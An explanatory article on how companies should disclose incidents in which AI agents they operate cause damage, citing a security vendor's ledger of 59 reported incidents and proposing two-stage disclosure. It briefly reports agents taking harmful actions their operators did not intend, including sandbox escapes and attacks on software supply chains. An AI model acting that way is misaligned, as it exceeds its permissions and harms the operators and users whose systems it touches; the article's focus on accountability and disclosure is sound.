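A company faces the same questions about what to publish when it discovers that an agent it runs has done damage. There may be no outside finder to press for an answer, and the company may be the only one with the logs.

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports the ledger's figures as of 30 October. It listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, including sandbox escapes and attacks on software supply chains. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

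These counts come from one vendor, Manifold, and depend on how it defines an incident and a full explanation. The 70 days include any time before an affected company noticed the problem, so the figure doesn't measure how long companies stayed silent after finding out. But the ledger omits undisclosed incidents, so if many companies are still investigating or have decided to say nothing, the typical delay is longer than the reported median.

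Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days is far too long, though he accepts that the right delay depends on the incident and how long the company needs to fix the vulnerability. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggests that companies use CVE disclosures as a rough guide to what they should publish, and that they often contact users of the software before the public announcement.

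A company could meet both concerns by publishing in two steps. Anyone whose systems the agent touched needs to know within days which accounts and times were involved, so that they can replace credentials and check their logs. The company can publish its explanation of the cause later, once it has tested it. Manifold is right to ask for the exact model and version, but other operators will learn more from the agent's permissions, the path it took and the missing check, because they can look for the same combination in systems that run other models.
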